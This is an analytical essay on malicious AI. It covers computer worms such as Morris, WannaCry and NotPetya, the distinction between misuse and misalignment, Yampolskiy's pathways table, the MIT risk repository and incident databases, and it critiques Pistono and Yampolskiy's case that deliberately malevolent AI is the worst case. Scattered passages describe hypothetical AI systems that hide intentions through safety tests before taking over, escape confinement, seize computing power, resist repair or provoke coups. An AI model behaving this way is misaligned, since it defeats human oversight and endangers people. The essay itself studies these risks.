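# Malicious AI: software designed for harm, and the misuse of capable AI systems

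## What counts as harmful intelligent software

Malicious AI is artificial intelligence that someone builds to do harm, alters so that it does harm, or turns to a harmful use. The term covers things as different as a computer virus with an AI model inside it and a drone that picks its own targets, and it also takes in an ordinary chatbot in the hands of a criminal. Philosophers and computer scientists began to name and sort these dangers in about 2011, when no AI system could do most of what they had in mind. That has changed. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, report that AI systems can now find and exploit flaws in real software. (Both work at GovAI, a non-profit that studies how to govern AI.)

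### Malware and worms

Much of the vocabulary comes from computer security. Malware, short for malicious software, is any program that its author wrote to do harm. Viruses and worms are its best-known forms, and people often confuse them. Spafford (2003), in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, gives the usual definitions. A virus is code that adds itself to another program and runs only when that program runs. A worm runs independently and sends complete working copies of itself to other machines, with no help from a person. (Lists of famous worms often include ILOVEYOU, from 2000, which spread only when people opened an email attachment. Spafford thought it closer to a Trojan horse, malware that passes for something harmless.)

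A program can copy itself without doing harm. In the late 1970s, researchers at Xerox built the first programs called worms, which did useful work across a network. The damage from malware usually comes from its payload, the part that carries out the attacker's purpose inside the machine. In ransomware, for instance, the payload encrypts the victim's files, and the attacker demands money to unlock them.

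A worm also needs a way into a computer, most often a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software that weakens its security. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is an update from the software's maker that fixes it.

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the first worm to cause wide disruption on the internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers. The worm reportedly reached up to 6,000 of them within hours, according to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a study by the auditors of the US Congress. Spafford gives a range of 3,000 to 6,000. The worm had no destructive payload, but it infected the same machines repeatedly until some were running so many copies that they could do nothing else. GAO found no permanent damage but warned that a few changes to the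 code could have caused a great deal.

According to *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989), some people thought Morris's worm had escaped by accident during testing, while others thought he had released it on purpose to expose lax security. The World Economic Forum's *30 years ago, the world's first cyberattack set the stage* (2018) reports that a court sentenced him to three years' probation and fined him roughly $10,000. An appeals court later held that prosecutors had not needed to prove that he intended to cause the damage.

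WannaCry was ransomware that spread as a worm. On 12 May 2017 it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's National Audit Office, the state auditor, on how the attack affected health care in England. The attack did not specifically target the National Health Service (NHS), but it disrupted at least 80 of its 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and similar services, and infected 595 family doctors' practices. Staff cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Halstead and Righetti judge that the attackers apparently wanted to raise money for North Korea. On the evening of the attack, a security researcher activated a kill switch, a feature of the code that stopped it from locking more machines and seems to have been there by accident.

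NotPetya followed on 27 June 2017. It struck government bodies and infrastructure in Ukraine, then spread out of control between company networks and reached dozens of unrelated businesses. The Maritime Executive's *Six Russian GRU Agents Indicted in Connection With NotPetya Attack* lists the shipping line Maersk among them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) reports that a hospital group in Pennsylvania lost its most important computer systems for about a week. The indictment names six officers of Russian military intelligence and accuses four of them of writing parts of NotPetya. These are charges, not convictions. Halstead and Righetti think the attackers aimed at Ukraine and did not foresee also hurting companies in Russia. They estimate the economic damage at about ten times that of WannaCry.

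Both 2017 worms relied on exploits that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published the exploits that April.

### Why a patch stops a worm

Every copy of a conventional worm carries the same exploits, which its author chose before releasing it. Once a computer's owner patches the flaw an exploit uses, that exploit fails on the machine, and the worm cannot find another flaw to use. As more owners install the patch, each copy reaches fewer machines and the outbreak dies away. In 1988, researchers at Berkeley posted patches for all the flaws that year's worm used about a day after it appeared. Reynolds writes that the worm stopped once sites had installed them, except that a repaired machine could be reinfected by an infected machine it trusted.

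But a patch protects only computers that have it installed. The NHS's technology body had sent critical alerts in March and April 2017, weeks before WannaCry. The National Audit Office found that every NHS organisation the worm infected was running either unpatched Windows or a version that Microsoft no longer supported.

Better patching seems to have made large worms rare. Halstead and Righetti use a dataset of 17 major worm attacks between 1998 and 2023, in which only WannaCry and NotPetya date from after 2008. They distrust the dataset's damage figures but think the decline is real, partly because security habits changed. When Microsoft changed the default update setting for Windows XP in 2004, the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5% to 90%.

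Their risk estimates leave out worms that can rewrite their own code after release. The 1988 outbreak ended because people closed the flaws the worm relied on and it could not find new ones. A worm that could find new flaws would not have that weakness, which is a large part of why people worry about combining worms with AI.

### Language models, agents and safeguards

Most recent work on malicious AI concerns language models. A language model learns from a very large body of text and can then write, answer questions and produce computer code. Training sets the huge collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine its behaviour, so its makers do not write that behaviour line by line. As a result, a model that a company trained to help programmers can also help someone write malware, since both tasks use much the same skills.

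An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act on a computer over many steps. It can run a command, read the result and use it to choose the next command. This matters a good deal for misuse because a language model alone gives a criminal only text, while an agent can also do some of the work that remains.

Safeguards are the measures a model's maker takes to prevent harmful use. The maker can train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor what customers do with it, and close the accounts of those who abuse it. Monitoring and account bans depend on the maker running the model on its own computers and giving customers remote access.

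An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Researchers and small companies benefit a lot because they can study and adapt the model without asking permission. But the maker cannot see what people do with their copies, or stop someone from misusing one by closing their account.

### Design, misuse and misalignment

The harm an AI system causes can come from its designers, its users, or aims that no one intended it to have.

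Software is designed for harm when its developer intended the damage. NotPetya is a clear example in ordinary software, if the US charges are right. The AI equivalent is malevolent AI, a system whose designer intended it to do harm. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gave robot soldiers, drones and cyber weapons as the main examples at the time. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sometimes also uses "malevolent" for systems that turn out badly by mistake. The word is more useful if it refers only to systems designed to do harm.

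Misuse occurs when a person does harm with an AI system that its maker did not build for harm. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that attackers had used its general-purpose models for hacking. Halstead and Righetti ran a second round of their expert survey partly so that respondents could take this into account. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described the idea in *Information Hazards* (2011) as the risk that a system working exactly as specified will serve a harmful purpose. His example was a future dictator whose security service looks through citizens' old emails and search queries, including those they wrote before the dictator came to power.

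An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that neither its makers nor its users intended. Yampolskiy gives the hypothetical example of a system that only answers questions in one field, but tries to get more computing power to do its job, whatever the consequences. Nobody in this example intends harm, and the system doesn't have to be hostile to people. As Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) write in *Unethical Research*, "it is sufficient for it to be neutral to our needs."

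The distinction affects which safeguards work. A company can help prevent misuse by monitoring its customers and closing accounts. These measures do little about misalignment, which can cause harm even when every customer is honest, so the company has to study and correct the model itself. A developer who intends harm will not install safeguards.

Some cases fit more than one description. Yampolskiy imagines an AI system built to cure cancer. A hacker breaks in and reverses the measure the system uses to score its results, so it now tries to cause as many cancers as possible. The makers built a benign system, as in misuse, but the hacker gave it a harmful aim, as the designer of a malevolent AI does. Someone who saw only the system's behaviour would probably call it misaligned. Yampolskiy's table of pathways to dangerous AI lists the case under deliberate harm after release. That seems sensible,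 though it doesn't settle whether the hacker counts as a user or a second designer.

The 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya raise a similar question about real tools. The NSA developed exploits that other people, with different aims, built into the worms.

### Hazardous intelligent software and the AI hazard

In *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012), a paper about how to confine a very capable AI system, Yampolskiy defined hazardous software as software "specifically designed for malicious purposes", such as viruses, worms and spyware. Yampolskiy's term for hazardous software that also has the abilities of a "truly artificially intelligent" system, such as an artificially intelligent virus, is hazardous intelligent software. Yampolskiy called the likely consequences "unquestionably disastrous", arguing that software already controls financial trading, nuclear power plants and traffic lights,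 so a more intelligent attacker would have many targets.

The definition sets a condition about purpose, which is fairly clear, and one about ability, which is unclear because the definition gives no threshold for "truly artificially intelligent." Conficker, a 2008 worm, changed its code after release but was not an AI system, so adaptability alone cannot be enough. Malware that consults a language model while it runs is harder to classify, because it may use the model for something trivial.

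A year earlier, in *Information Hazards*, Bostrom had drawn a different line. He defined an "artificial intelligence hazard" as a computer-related risk in which the danger comes mainly from "the cognitive sophistication of the program" rather than from the equipment it controls at the start. He contrasted this with a "robot hazard", such as a driverless vehicle that can launch missiles on its own initiative. Such a vehicle could kill people even if its program were quite unintelligent. His example of an AI hazard is a superintelligence, a program far more capable than any human, that can only exchange text with its keepers. It might talk or hack its way out of confinement, then persuade people to act for it or take over machines. Bostrom thought an AI would have to be "very advanced" to be dangerous in this way.

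Yampolskiy's papers of 2015 and 2016 quote the two definitions close together, but the definitions cover different sets of systems. Bostrom's definition does not depend on intention. A superintelligence that escapes from well-meaning makers is an artificial intelligence hazard but not hazardous intelligent software, because nobody designed it for harm. A flying bomb with simple image recognition is closer to hazardous intelligent software than to an artificial intelligence hazard, because its makers meant it to kill and it contains a little AI, but nearly all of the danger comes from the explosive.

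Asking a general-purpose language model for help with an ordinary worm is misuse, because the person supplies the aim. Neither term fits this case. The worm is hazardous software, but the model is not, because its maker built it for other purposes and Bostrom was thinking of programs that are dangerous through their own ingenuity and agency.

### What kinds of evidence there are

From 2012 to 2016, writers on malicious AI had to rely almost entirely on argument, which can show that a danger is possible and what it would depend on but is a poor guide to how likely it is.

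Laboratory experiments can show that a system does a specific thing, such as copying itself to another computer, under conditions the researchers chose. Those conditions are often easier than the real world, since test networks may lack defenders and the researchers may have told the system what to do. Trials with volunteers measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from AI, by comparing people who have AI with similar people who do not. Measuring uplift matters because a model can give correct answers about a dangerous task without making anyone better at carrying it out.

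Expert surveys are useful for events that have not happened yet and so cannot be counted. Their weakness is that the answers are opinions, often from few people. In the first round of Halstead and Righetti's survey, 13 practised forecasters and 8 security experts replied. Halstead and Righetti had recruited the experts largely because they were available.

Attacks that investigators find in use show what people have actually done, which experiments cannot. But they are a skewed sample because it leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. The records of AI companies and governments cover many more cases and can show which kinds of misuse are common, but a company sees only its own customers and decides what to publish. Military use provides the clearest examples of software and weapons designed to do damage, some of them developed over years with large budgets. It is also the most secretive area,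 and many of the public accounts come from governments with an interest in how the events are presented.

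## Classifying dangerous AI by cause and timing

An AI system may be dangerous as soon as its makers finish it, or it may become dangerous later. Yampolskiy's 2015 taxonomy combines these two timings with four possible causes in a table of eight "pathways" to dangerous AI. As far as he knew, nobody had tried to classify them systematically before. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) later used the table as the starting point for a database that now holds more than 1,700 risks.

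### The eight pathways

The two stages in the table are before and after deployment, which is roughly when a system goes into use. Three of the four causes lie outside the system. People may make a system dangerous on purpose or, through poor design, by mistake. The third cause, "environment", covers any accident in the system's surroundings. The fourth, "independently", covers systems that become dangerous by modifying themselves.

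| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A military builds a robot soldier | A user orders a safe system to do something illegal |
| By mistake | Designers give the system goals that conflict with human values | The system misunderstands a spoken command |
| Environment | Researchers extract a complete AI program from an alien signal | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that kept the system friendly |
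| Independently | A simple "seed" AI keeps improving itself and starts to pursue its own goals | A superhuman AI passes every safety test for years while waiting to take over |

Yampolskiy gives several more examples for most of the cells. Deliberate harm before deployment includes sabotage by an insider (a programmer, a tester, "even janitor") or by hackers who alter the code of an unfinished project. It also includes feeding a system unsafe training data, now called data poisoning. After deployment, hackers might take over a system or reverse its goal, and someone might blackmail an AI that cares about its own survival. The mistakes range from simple bugs to failing to make the system accept correction from its designers. The misheard command is an old joke about speech recognition, in which "recognize speech" comes out as "wreck a nice beach."

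Malevolent AI, in the strict sense, belongs under "on purpose, before deployment", and misuse belongs under "on purpose, after deployment". Misalignment can come from mistakes or self-modification at either stage, so the table spreads misaligned systems across several cells. But it puts a criminal customer in the same cell as a hacker who rewrites the system. This makes the table less useful for preventing harm, since closing an account may stop the customer but not the hacker.

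The examples also differ enormously in how likely they are. Militaries were already flying armed drones in 2015, with a person approving each attack, but nobody has ever received an AI program from space. Yampolskiy thought the film plot in which a machine becomes self-aware and rebels was probably the least likely path, and that deliberate malevolent design was the most important problem. He states these opinions in the text around the table, but the table itself lists the alien signal and the robot soldier without showing that one is more likely than the other.

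### A shopping bot in the table

As one example of deliberate harm, Yampolskiy wrote that people may create malicious software to commit crimes while shielding themselves from legal responsibility. He cited a then-recent news report about a program that bought illegal goods from hidden websites.

The program was the Random Darknet Shopper, by the London-based Swiss artists !Mediengruppe Bitnik. According to Sophos (2015), it had $100 in bitcoin a week to spend on random items from the darknet, a part of the internet that ordinary browsers cannot reach. The purchases went on show at a gallery in St. Gallen, Switzerland, on 18 October 2014. Next Nature (2015) reports that on 12 January 2015, the day after the exhibition closed, the public prosecutor's office seized the bot and everything it had bought.

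The bot's purchases included ten ecstasy pills and a scan of a fake Hungarian passport. Accounts differ on how much of the rest was illegal. Vice counts 12 legal items out of 13, and Engadget (2015) also describes most of the purchases as legal. *Police release MDMA-buying online art bot without charge* (Gorton, 2015), however, mentions counterfeit clothing and untaxed cigarettes.

That April the artists learned that they would face no charges. In the order, as the artists quoted it, the prosecutor accepted that possessing the ecstasy was a reasonable way to spark public debate. Naked Security reports that the authorities destroyed the pills and returned everything else, including the laptop that ran the bot, and that the bot later started making purchases again.

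The bot could be placed under "on purpose, before deployment" because the artists programmed it from the start to buy at random in places where illegal goods were easy to find, so they could expect it to buy some. But they seem to have had no wish to hurt anyone, and they showed its purchases in a gallery under their own name, which people who want to hide behind a machine do not usually do.

If "on purpose" requires that the artists wanted this particular purchase, buying the pills looks more like a mistake after deployment. Yampolskiy's examples of such mistakes include a user giving a running system a poorly thought-through command, and "buy anything" would qualify. The environment category arguably fits too, since the bot's choices depended on what sellers were offering that week. Only "independently" is easy to rule out, because nothing in the accounts suggests the program modified itself.

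The original placement is correct if "on purpose" means that the makers could foresee the result. But the word "malicious" suggests that Yampolskiy meant they intended harm, in which case the placement is wrong. The bot also picked items at random, which takes no intelligence, so it is a better example of automated crime than of dangerous AI.

### Where the cells overlap

Yampolskiy concedes that most of the problems could go in more than one cell, and says he put each where it was most likely to occur. Bad training data, for example, appears under deliberate harm when someone supplies it on purpose. But it also explains why IBM's question-answering system Watson swore. Yampolskiy lists that case under "independently, after deployment", next to superhuman machines that rewrite themselves, though Watson was not such a machine. A system's attempts to get more computing power likewise appear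 both as a mistake and as a result of self-improvement.

The division by timing is no clearer. Dangerous properties can enter a system both before and after deployment, as he acknowledges. For the fourth cause, an AI that keeps improving itself, he finds the boundary "very blurry" and instead separates cases by whether they occur before or after the system exceeds human ability, so the columns no longer mean what they do for the first three causes. One of the cases under "after deployment" is an unsafe AI that activists release from a locked laboratory, although its makers never meant to deploy it.

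He also grants that communities disagree about what is dangerous. An AI that the Islamic State built to enforce Sharia law might seem malevolent in the West, and one that the West built to enforce liberal democracy might seem malevolent to the Islamic State. He classifies these systems as mistakes, although their builders got what they wanted. The disagreement is a deeper problem than the overlaps, because more careful definitions of cause and timing would not remove it. Someone has to decide that a system is dangerous before anyone can use the table to explain how it became dangerous. Swiss prosecutors decided that an exhibition containing illegal drugs was acceptable, but prosecutors elsewhere might have disagreed.

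### The MIT AI Risk Repository

By the early 2020s there were dozens of lists of AI risks, which often used the same word for different problems. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected 777 risks from 43 such documents and produced two schemes for sorting them, one by the kind of harm and one by its causes. They began the second scheme with Yampolskiy's table because it was simple, comprehensive and widely cited, and defined its categories well enough.

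The repository keeps only part of Yampolskiy's table, because the researchers tried to sort real entries with it and changed what didn't work. They first split his "cause" into two questions: whether the danger came from inside or outside the system, and whether it was intentional. Coders found the inside-or-outside question too vague, so the team asked instead whether a human or an AI had acted. The team also dropped "environment" as a separate cause, because coders had used it only to record that nobody had acted. An outside reviewer then objected that a tool is no more an "actor" than a gun is, and the team changed the word to "entity".

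The final version classifies each risk by entity (human, AI or other), intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and timing (before deployment, after deployment or other). Timing changed least from Yampolskiy's classification, but he never defined deployment. Slattery and colleagues counted a product as deployed when end users, and not only developers, are using it. By that standard the Random Darknet Shopper was arguably never deployed, because only its makers ran it.

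The meaning of intent changed more. When the team first translated Yampolskiy's table into their own terms, they treated every danger that arose "independently" as unintentional. In the finished scheme, a risk caused by an AI system can count as intentional if the harm is an expected outcome of the system pursuing a goal, so "intentional" in the repository does not imply that any person meant harm. The team coded 51% of the entries about AI systems pursuing their own goals against human ones as intentional acts by an AI, which most people would call misalignment.

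In December 2025, the MIT AI Risk Repository announced nine more frameworks and about 200 more risk categories (*Repository Update*, 2025). Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) count 1,725 risks from 74 documents in *The AI risk repository*, and could code 1,480 of them by cause. The share of risks in each category has changed little, except for a drop in the share that authors attribute to AI systems.

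| | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| **Entity** | | |
| Human | 34% | 38% |
| AI | 51% | 42% |
| Other | 15% | 20% |
| **Intent** | | |
| Intentional | 35% | 35% |
| Unintentional | 37% | 35% |
| Other | 27% | 30% |
| **Timing** | | |
| Before deployment | 10% | 13% |
| After deployment | 65% | 62% |
| Other | 24% | 25% |

*"Other" includes entries that were unclear or fitted both options. Rounding means that some groups do not add up to 100%.*

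Slattery and colleagues classify about 23% of their coded risks as intentional and caused by humans. Most of these, 18% of all coded risks, arise after deployment, which is the most common combination of entity, intent and timing. Only 2% of all coded risks are intentional, caused by humans and arise before deployment, the closest match to the category where Yampolskiy put robot soldiers and cyber weapons.

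Writers on AI risk may have neglected systems built for harm, but part of the gap comes from how people describe risks. The team's own example of a risk after deployment is that someone may use AI to create biological weapons, and many authors would describe an autonomous weapon by its use too, even though its designers chose its purpose long before anyone used it. Authors also mean different things by timing. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) arranges harms by stage of development, but its harms before deployment are things like privacy violations in training data, carbon emissions and poor pay for data labellers. These harms happen before release, whereas Yampolskiy was interested in dangers that begin before release, most of which do their damage afterwards. *LLM Harms* also puts misuse in a separate category outside the timeline.

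A collection like MIT's helps expose gaps. Slattery and colleagues found that the average framework covers only 8 of the repository's 24 kinds of harm, and that just 7% of frameworks mention risks from several AI systems interacting. A company can compare its safety plan with the list to see what it has left out. The researchers also worry that heavy attention to deployed systems may lead people to overlook threats from development.

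The shares are almost no guide to how likely or serious a risk is, since the team recorded neither. They are shares of entries in documents, so a danger that many authors list can appear many times, and a framework with fifty subheadings counts for more than one with five. The 2% is not a forecast that deliberate design will cause 2% of the harm. Even as a description of the literature, the figures are somewhat uncertain, because one reviewer coded each risk and nobody has tested whether outsiders would sort the entries the same way.

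### Classifications built from incidents

Another approach starts with things that have gone wrong. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports from the public, the press, industry and researchers, has more than 1,600 entries, according to *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has over 17,000, which language models gather from the international news.

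*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) classifies 133 incidents that appeared in the AI Incident Database between 30 May and 17 November 2025. Its nine categories are designed to help organisations estimate what an AI failure might cost them. Misuse accounted for 81 incidents (61%) and unreliable outputs, such as invented facts, for 36 (27%). Seven involved the supply chain, meaning components from other companies. The remaining nine incidents fell under the other six categories, which include bias, data poisoning and privacy.

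Huwyler presents the fact that every incident fitted a category as validation of the scheme. This is weak evidence, because nine broad categories will cover most incidents and some of them overlap. For example, a tampered-with open-source model could count as poisoning or as a supply chain failure. The 61% figure includes more than malicious use, because "misuse" here also covers unintended and unethical purposes, and employees' use of AI tools without their employer's approval.

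The paper also gives two incompatible descriptions of 133 incidents from the same database. The methods section gives the period as 2019 to 2025 and names unreliable outputs and biases as the most common failures. The results section gives a period of less than six months and lists misuse as by far the most common, with few cases of bias. The percentages are probably best treated as rough.

The 61% can't be compared directly with the 23% of risks in the MIT repository that humans cause intentionally, so the gap between them doesn't show that the literature underrates misuse. The MIT figure depends on which risks authors think are worth listing, while the 61% depends on what people notice and report. A fake video of a politician is meant to be seen, but a bank's lending model can become less accurate for months without anyone outside the bank finding out. Huwyler suspects that reporting bias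 explains the low counts for bias and for this kind of gradual decline.

Incident counts show that a kind of harm happens, which a list of possible risks cannot do. Estimating its probability also requires knowing how often people use the same systems without harm, which a database of failures does not record. The counts also don't measure severity, since an embarrassing chatbot answer and a crippling fraud each count as one incident. Huwyler plans to use the categories in simulations of financial loss, but the frequencies and costs would have to come from historical data and expert judgement.

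The AI Incident Database now includes among its taxonomies MIT's scheme of entity, intent and timing, which descends from Yampolskiy's table and can be used to classify real incidents. Most of these incidents will probably occur after deployment, whatever their origin, because a system nobody has used yet has had little chance to cause one.

Databases that depend on news and expert reports also miss harms that people mention only to each other. Rowe and colleagues used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found about 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI or fear of it. They built a taxonomy from these posts rather than from an existing one. It covered the established risks and added some that expert lists tend to overlook, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. Concern about agents causing privacy and security breaches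 grew over the period.

When the researchers checked a sample of the posts that the model had flagged, only 70% concerned harm from AI. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male and American. The method seems poorly suited to finding deliberate attacks, too. If a hacker uses an AI system to steal someone's data, the victim may not know about the theft and so wouldn't post about it.

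## The 2016 argument that AI built for harm is the worst case

At the end of the 2015 paper that contains the table of pathways, Yampolskiy argues that deliberately malevolent AI is the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against. He repeated this several times in 2016. In May of that year, Pistono and Yampolskiy followed up with *Unethical Research*, a paper about who might build such a system and what it would do to society. In a later interview, Daily Philosophy's *Roman Yampolskiy on the dangers of AI*, Yampolskiy still called a malevolent actor the worst situation.

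The argument has three steps:

1. A designer who wants to do harm can give an AI system any fault that other systems have by accident.
2. A malevolent AI can therefore be dangerous in every way that other AI systems can, and it also has a designer who wants the damage.
3. So malevolent AI is the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against.

Yampolskiy states the premise and the conclusion and says the connection between them is "easy to see". The middle step is a reconstruction of what he probably had in mind.

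### What follows from being able to include every fault

The premise is roughly right, because someone who understands a bug that a programmer could create by mistake can usually create it deliberately. Nobody can deliberately add a fault that is still undiscovered, but malicious programmers make mistakes too, so their systems may have such faults anyway.

If people could deliberately build every harmful system that could also arise by accident, the worst system they could build on purpose would be at least as harmful as the worst accidental one, because the maximum over a set can't be lower than the maximum over one of its subsets. The two could still be equally harmful, and the comparison covers only the worst cases, not the typical malevolent AI. Similarly, an engineer who wanted a bridge to collapse could copy the faults of any bridge that ever fell, but it doesn't follow that saboteurs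 cause most collapses, or the deadliest ones.

"Most dangerous" can also mean likely to cause the most harm overall. That depends on how many people try to build malevolent AI, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. Suppose careless developers release a hundred harmful systems for every one that a malicious developer releases, and the malicious one does ten times as much damage as each of the others. Accidents would then cause ten times as much harm in total. Other numbers could reverse the result, and Yampolskiy gives no estimates of these quantities.

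A designer who can include a fault may not want to. A dictator who orders a surveillance system wants it to obey, so he would object to one that ignored commands as much as anyone else would. Many faults, such as misunderstanding instructions, would also make an AI less effective at doing harm. Only someone who wanted unlimited destruction would have a reason to give up control, and even that person would need a system that worked.

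Another problem with the argument is that an AI system would have to be extremely capable to do catastrophic damage. Building one that capable takes skill, money and computing power, whatever the maker's intentions, and a developer doesn't gain any of these by leaving out safety measures.

The claim about defence is stronger. A well-meaning company that finds a dangerous fault in its system normally wants to fix it. Pistono and Yampolskiy expect malicious makers to do the opposite and equip their AI to resist repair. But the police can arrest a malicious maker, and governments can try to deter one. Yampolskiy wrote that very little could be done to prevent malevolent AI until the law treats creating it as a crime, which suggests that the law could help. He was more pessimistic about the period after AI becomes widespread. Some writers had suggested that an early, benevolent superintelligence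 might become powerful enough to stop anyone from building a malevolent one. He thought this might work but would very likely fail, partly because of the order in which the systems might appear.

The argument works best against critics who said that the dangers predicted by AI safety research were side effects of particular designs and might never appear in real systems. Yampolskiy replied that this objection doesn't apply to systems that are dangerous by design. He is right, since better engineering that might prevent accidents won't stop people who want to cause harm. But a sceptic who doubts that anyone can build such a powerful AI has no reason to change their mind. Yampolskiy quotes a 2015 prediction that one "slightly deranged psycho-bot" could easily be a thousand times more destructive than a suicide bomber, but he gives no calculation to support the figure.

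The premise also became stronger as he repeated it. In 2015 he wrote that purposeful design "can include" all other types of unsafe modules. In *Fighting malevolent AI*, a June 2016 article for the general public in The Conversation, he wrote that it is "just as likely to include" all other types of safety problems. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) uses the same words. (The second author is apparently a joke about Microsoft's spell-checker.) The new wording is a claim about probability, so it needs evidence that the old wording did not, and neither 2016 text provides any. In The Conversation he also wrote that deliberate design will probably have the direst consequences, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

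### Who might build it

Pistono and Yampolskiy list eleven kinds of people and organisations that might try to create a malevolent AI, and say the list is far from complete.

| Who | What they would want |
|---|---|
| Militaries | Dominance, through cyber weapons and robot soldiers |
| Governments | To control people, establish hegemony or bring down other governments |
| Corporations | A monopoly, by illegal means |
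| Villains | To take over the world |
| Malicious hackers | To steal information or resources, or destroy computer infrastructure |
| Doomsday cults | The end of the world |
| People with depression | To die by suicide, using an AI |
| Psychopaths | A place in the history books |
| Criminals | A system that takes the risk and responsibility for them |
| "AI risk deniers" | To demonstrate that AI is not a risk |
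| Unethical AI safety researchers | To justify their funding and keep their jobs |

They write that the important thing to understand is how common such attempts will be and how many of these actors there are, but they estimate neither. The nearest thing to evidence about numbers is Yampolskiy's claim in the 2015 paper that militaries fund a majority of AI researchers. He cites no source, and a military grant doesn't show that its recipient is building a weapon.

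The worst case requires one group to have both the motive and the means. Of the actors on the list, militaries, governments and corporations have the money and staff to build advanced AI, but they mostly want power over other people, which they would lose if the system escaped their control or killed everyone. A doomsday cult may want everyone dead but would probably find it much harder to build the system.

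This makes the worst case less likely but doesn't rule it out. A state can lose control of a weapon it built for a limited purpose, as apparently happened with the worm NotPetya. Pistono and Yampolskiy also argue that people can find malevolent AI attractive without wanting human extinction, because they want to control certain groups or gain an advantage over someone.

The "AI risk deniers" don't really belong on the list. In the paper, they ignore caution because they want to prove a point, so any harm they did would be accidental. Yampolskiy's article in The Conversation is clearer about this, describing people who make errors while trying to support their argument. The article also omits villains and people with depression, which leaves nine kinds of actor.

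### Two conditions that would help

Despite its subtitle, *How to Create a Malevolent Artificial Intelligence*, the paper contains no instructions for building one. Pistono and Yampolskiy wanted AI researchers to discuss malicious designs as openly as security researchers discuss exploits, but they left out details that would help criminals unless these were obvious or quick to fix. They come closest to a design principle when they remark that doing the opposite of published safety advice would often produce a dangerous system. Ignoring safety advice in this way might well make an already capable system less safe, but it wouldn't add the capabilities a weak system lacks.

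They concentrate instead on two conditions, a lack of expert oversight and closed-source development. They propose oversight by a board of AI experts, who would examine each research proposal and decide whether it might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can solve problems of every kind. They doubt such a board could prevent an uncontrolled AGI but think it would at least delay one. They expect anyone planning a malevolent AI to oppose a global board, for instance by encouraging public doubt about the dangers. They also think at least one country would probably not join any treaty against AGI.

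Outsiders can't inspect the code of a closed-source system. Pistono and Yampolskiy argue that this would let a malicious group work almost unobserved, behind copyright, patents or "national security". They concede that open code could help less skilled people turn a safe AI into a malevolent one.

Pistono and Yampolskiy acknowledge that both conditions would also make it easier for well-meaning people to cause a disaster. They introduce the conditions as "design mistakes" that ill-informed developers might make. The conditions therefore can't explain why deliberate design should be worse than carelessness.

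Both conditions were also common in 2016. The global board was only a proposal, and closed commercial software was everywhere. Yet SiliconANGLE's *New research paper explains how to create a malevolent AI* (2016) reported no known cases of malevolent AI. The two conditions may make such a system easier to build, but they are not enough to produce one.

### The predicted effects on society

Pistono and Yampolskiy describe what a malevolent AI might do to the economy, government, law and the military. They assume a system far more capable than any that existed in 2016, one that could plan over years and hide what it was doing.

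They expect companies to replace workers with AI because it costs less, and they cite estimates that automation could affect as many as 47% of jobs in the United States and an average of 54% across the European Union. A malevolent AI could become the main supplier of this cheap labour and so gain control of things like food markets and power stations. They think it could dominate the market within a decade.

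They argue that governments would be vulnerable to disinformation that turned them against one another while the AI went unnoticed, and that several coups might happen at once. They also argue that security agencies have made this easier by collecting personal data on a mass scale.

They expect the AI to influence legislation through lobbying, which they think would cost it less than other ways of gaining power. They rely on the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig for the claim that 0.05% of the US population can consistently pass laws against the will of the majority.

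"Unethical Research: How to Create a Malevolent Artificial Intelligence" considers open military force very unlikely unless everything else fails, because it would alert people to the danger. This is a little odd, since the paper's list of actors begins with militaries building robot soldiers. The paper still argues that an advanced AI could easily start a global conflict, partly because people have already breached security at nuclear weapons facilities. But someone who gets past the guards is still far from being able to use the weapons.

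The designer hardly appears in any of these scenarios. A misaligned AI that sought power for some other reason could do all the same things. So the predictions, even if all correct, would not show that AI built for harm is worse than AI that goes wrong by accident.

The paper ends with ten possible outcomes, which the authors rank by their "(subjective)" sense of how bad they are. The list starts with an AI seizing resources such as land and water. Total surveillance comes further down, human extinction comes later still, and the last entry covers dangers nobody has thought of yet. The paper doesn't give a probability for any of the ten.

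### Orthogonality and "just add your own goals"

Pistono and Yampolskiy rely on the orthogonality thesis, which they take from a 2012 paper by Nick Bostrom. According to the thesis, an AI system could combine any level of intelligence with any goal. If that is right, making a malevolent AI more intelligent would not necessarily lead it to recognise cruelty as wrong and refuse to take part in it.

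The thesis is about which minds could exist. It doesn't imply that every combination is equally likely, or that anyone knows how to build the one they want. Developers find it hard to give a system exactly the goals they intend, and a malicious developer would face the same difficulty.

Orthogonality supports the fear of accidents as much as the fear of malice. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne sum up the common worry that, through either misuse or misalignment, a superhuman AI could pursue any kind of goal, including one that required destroying humanity.

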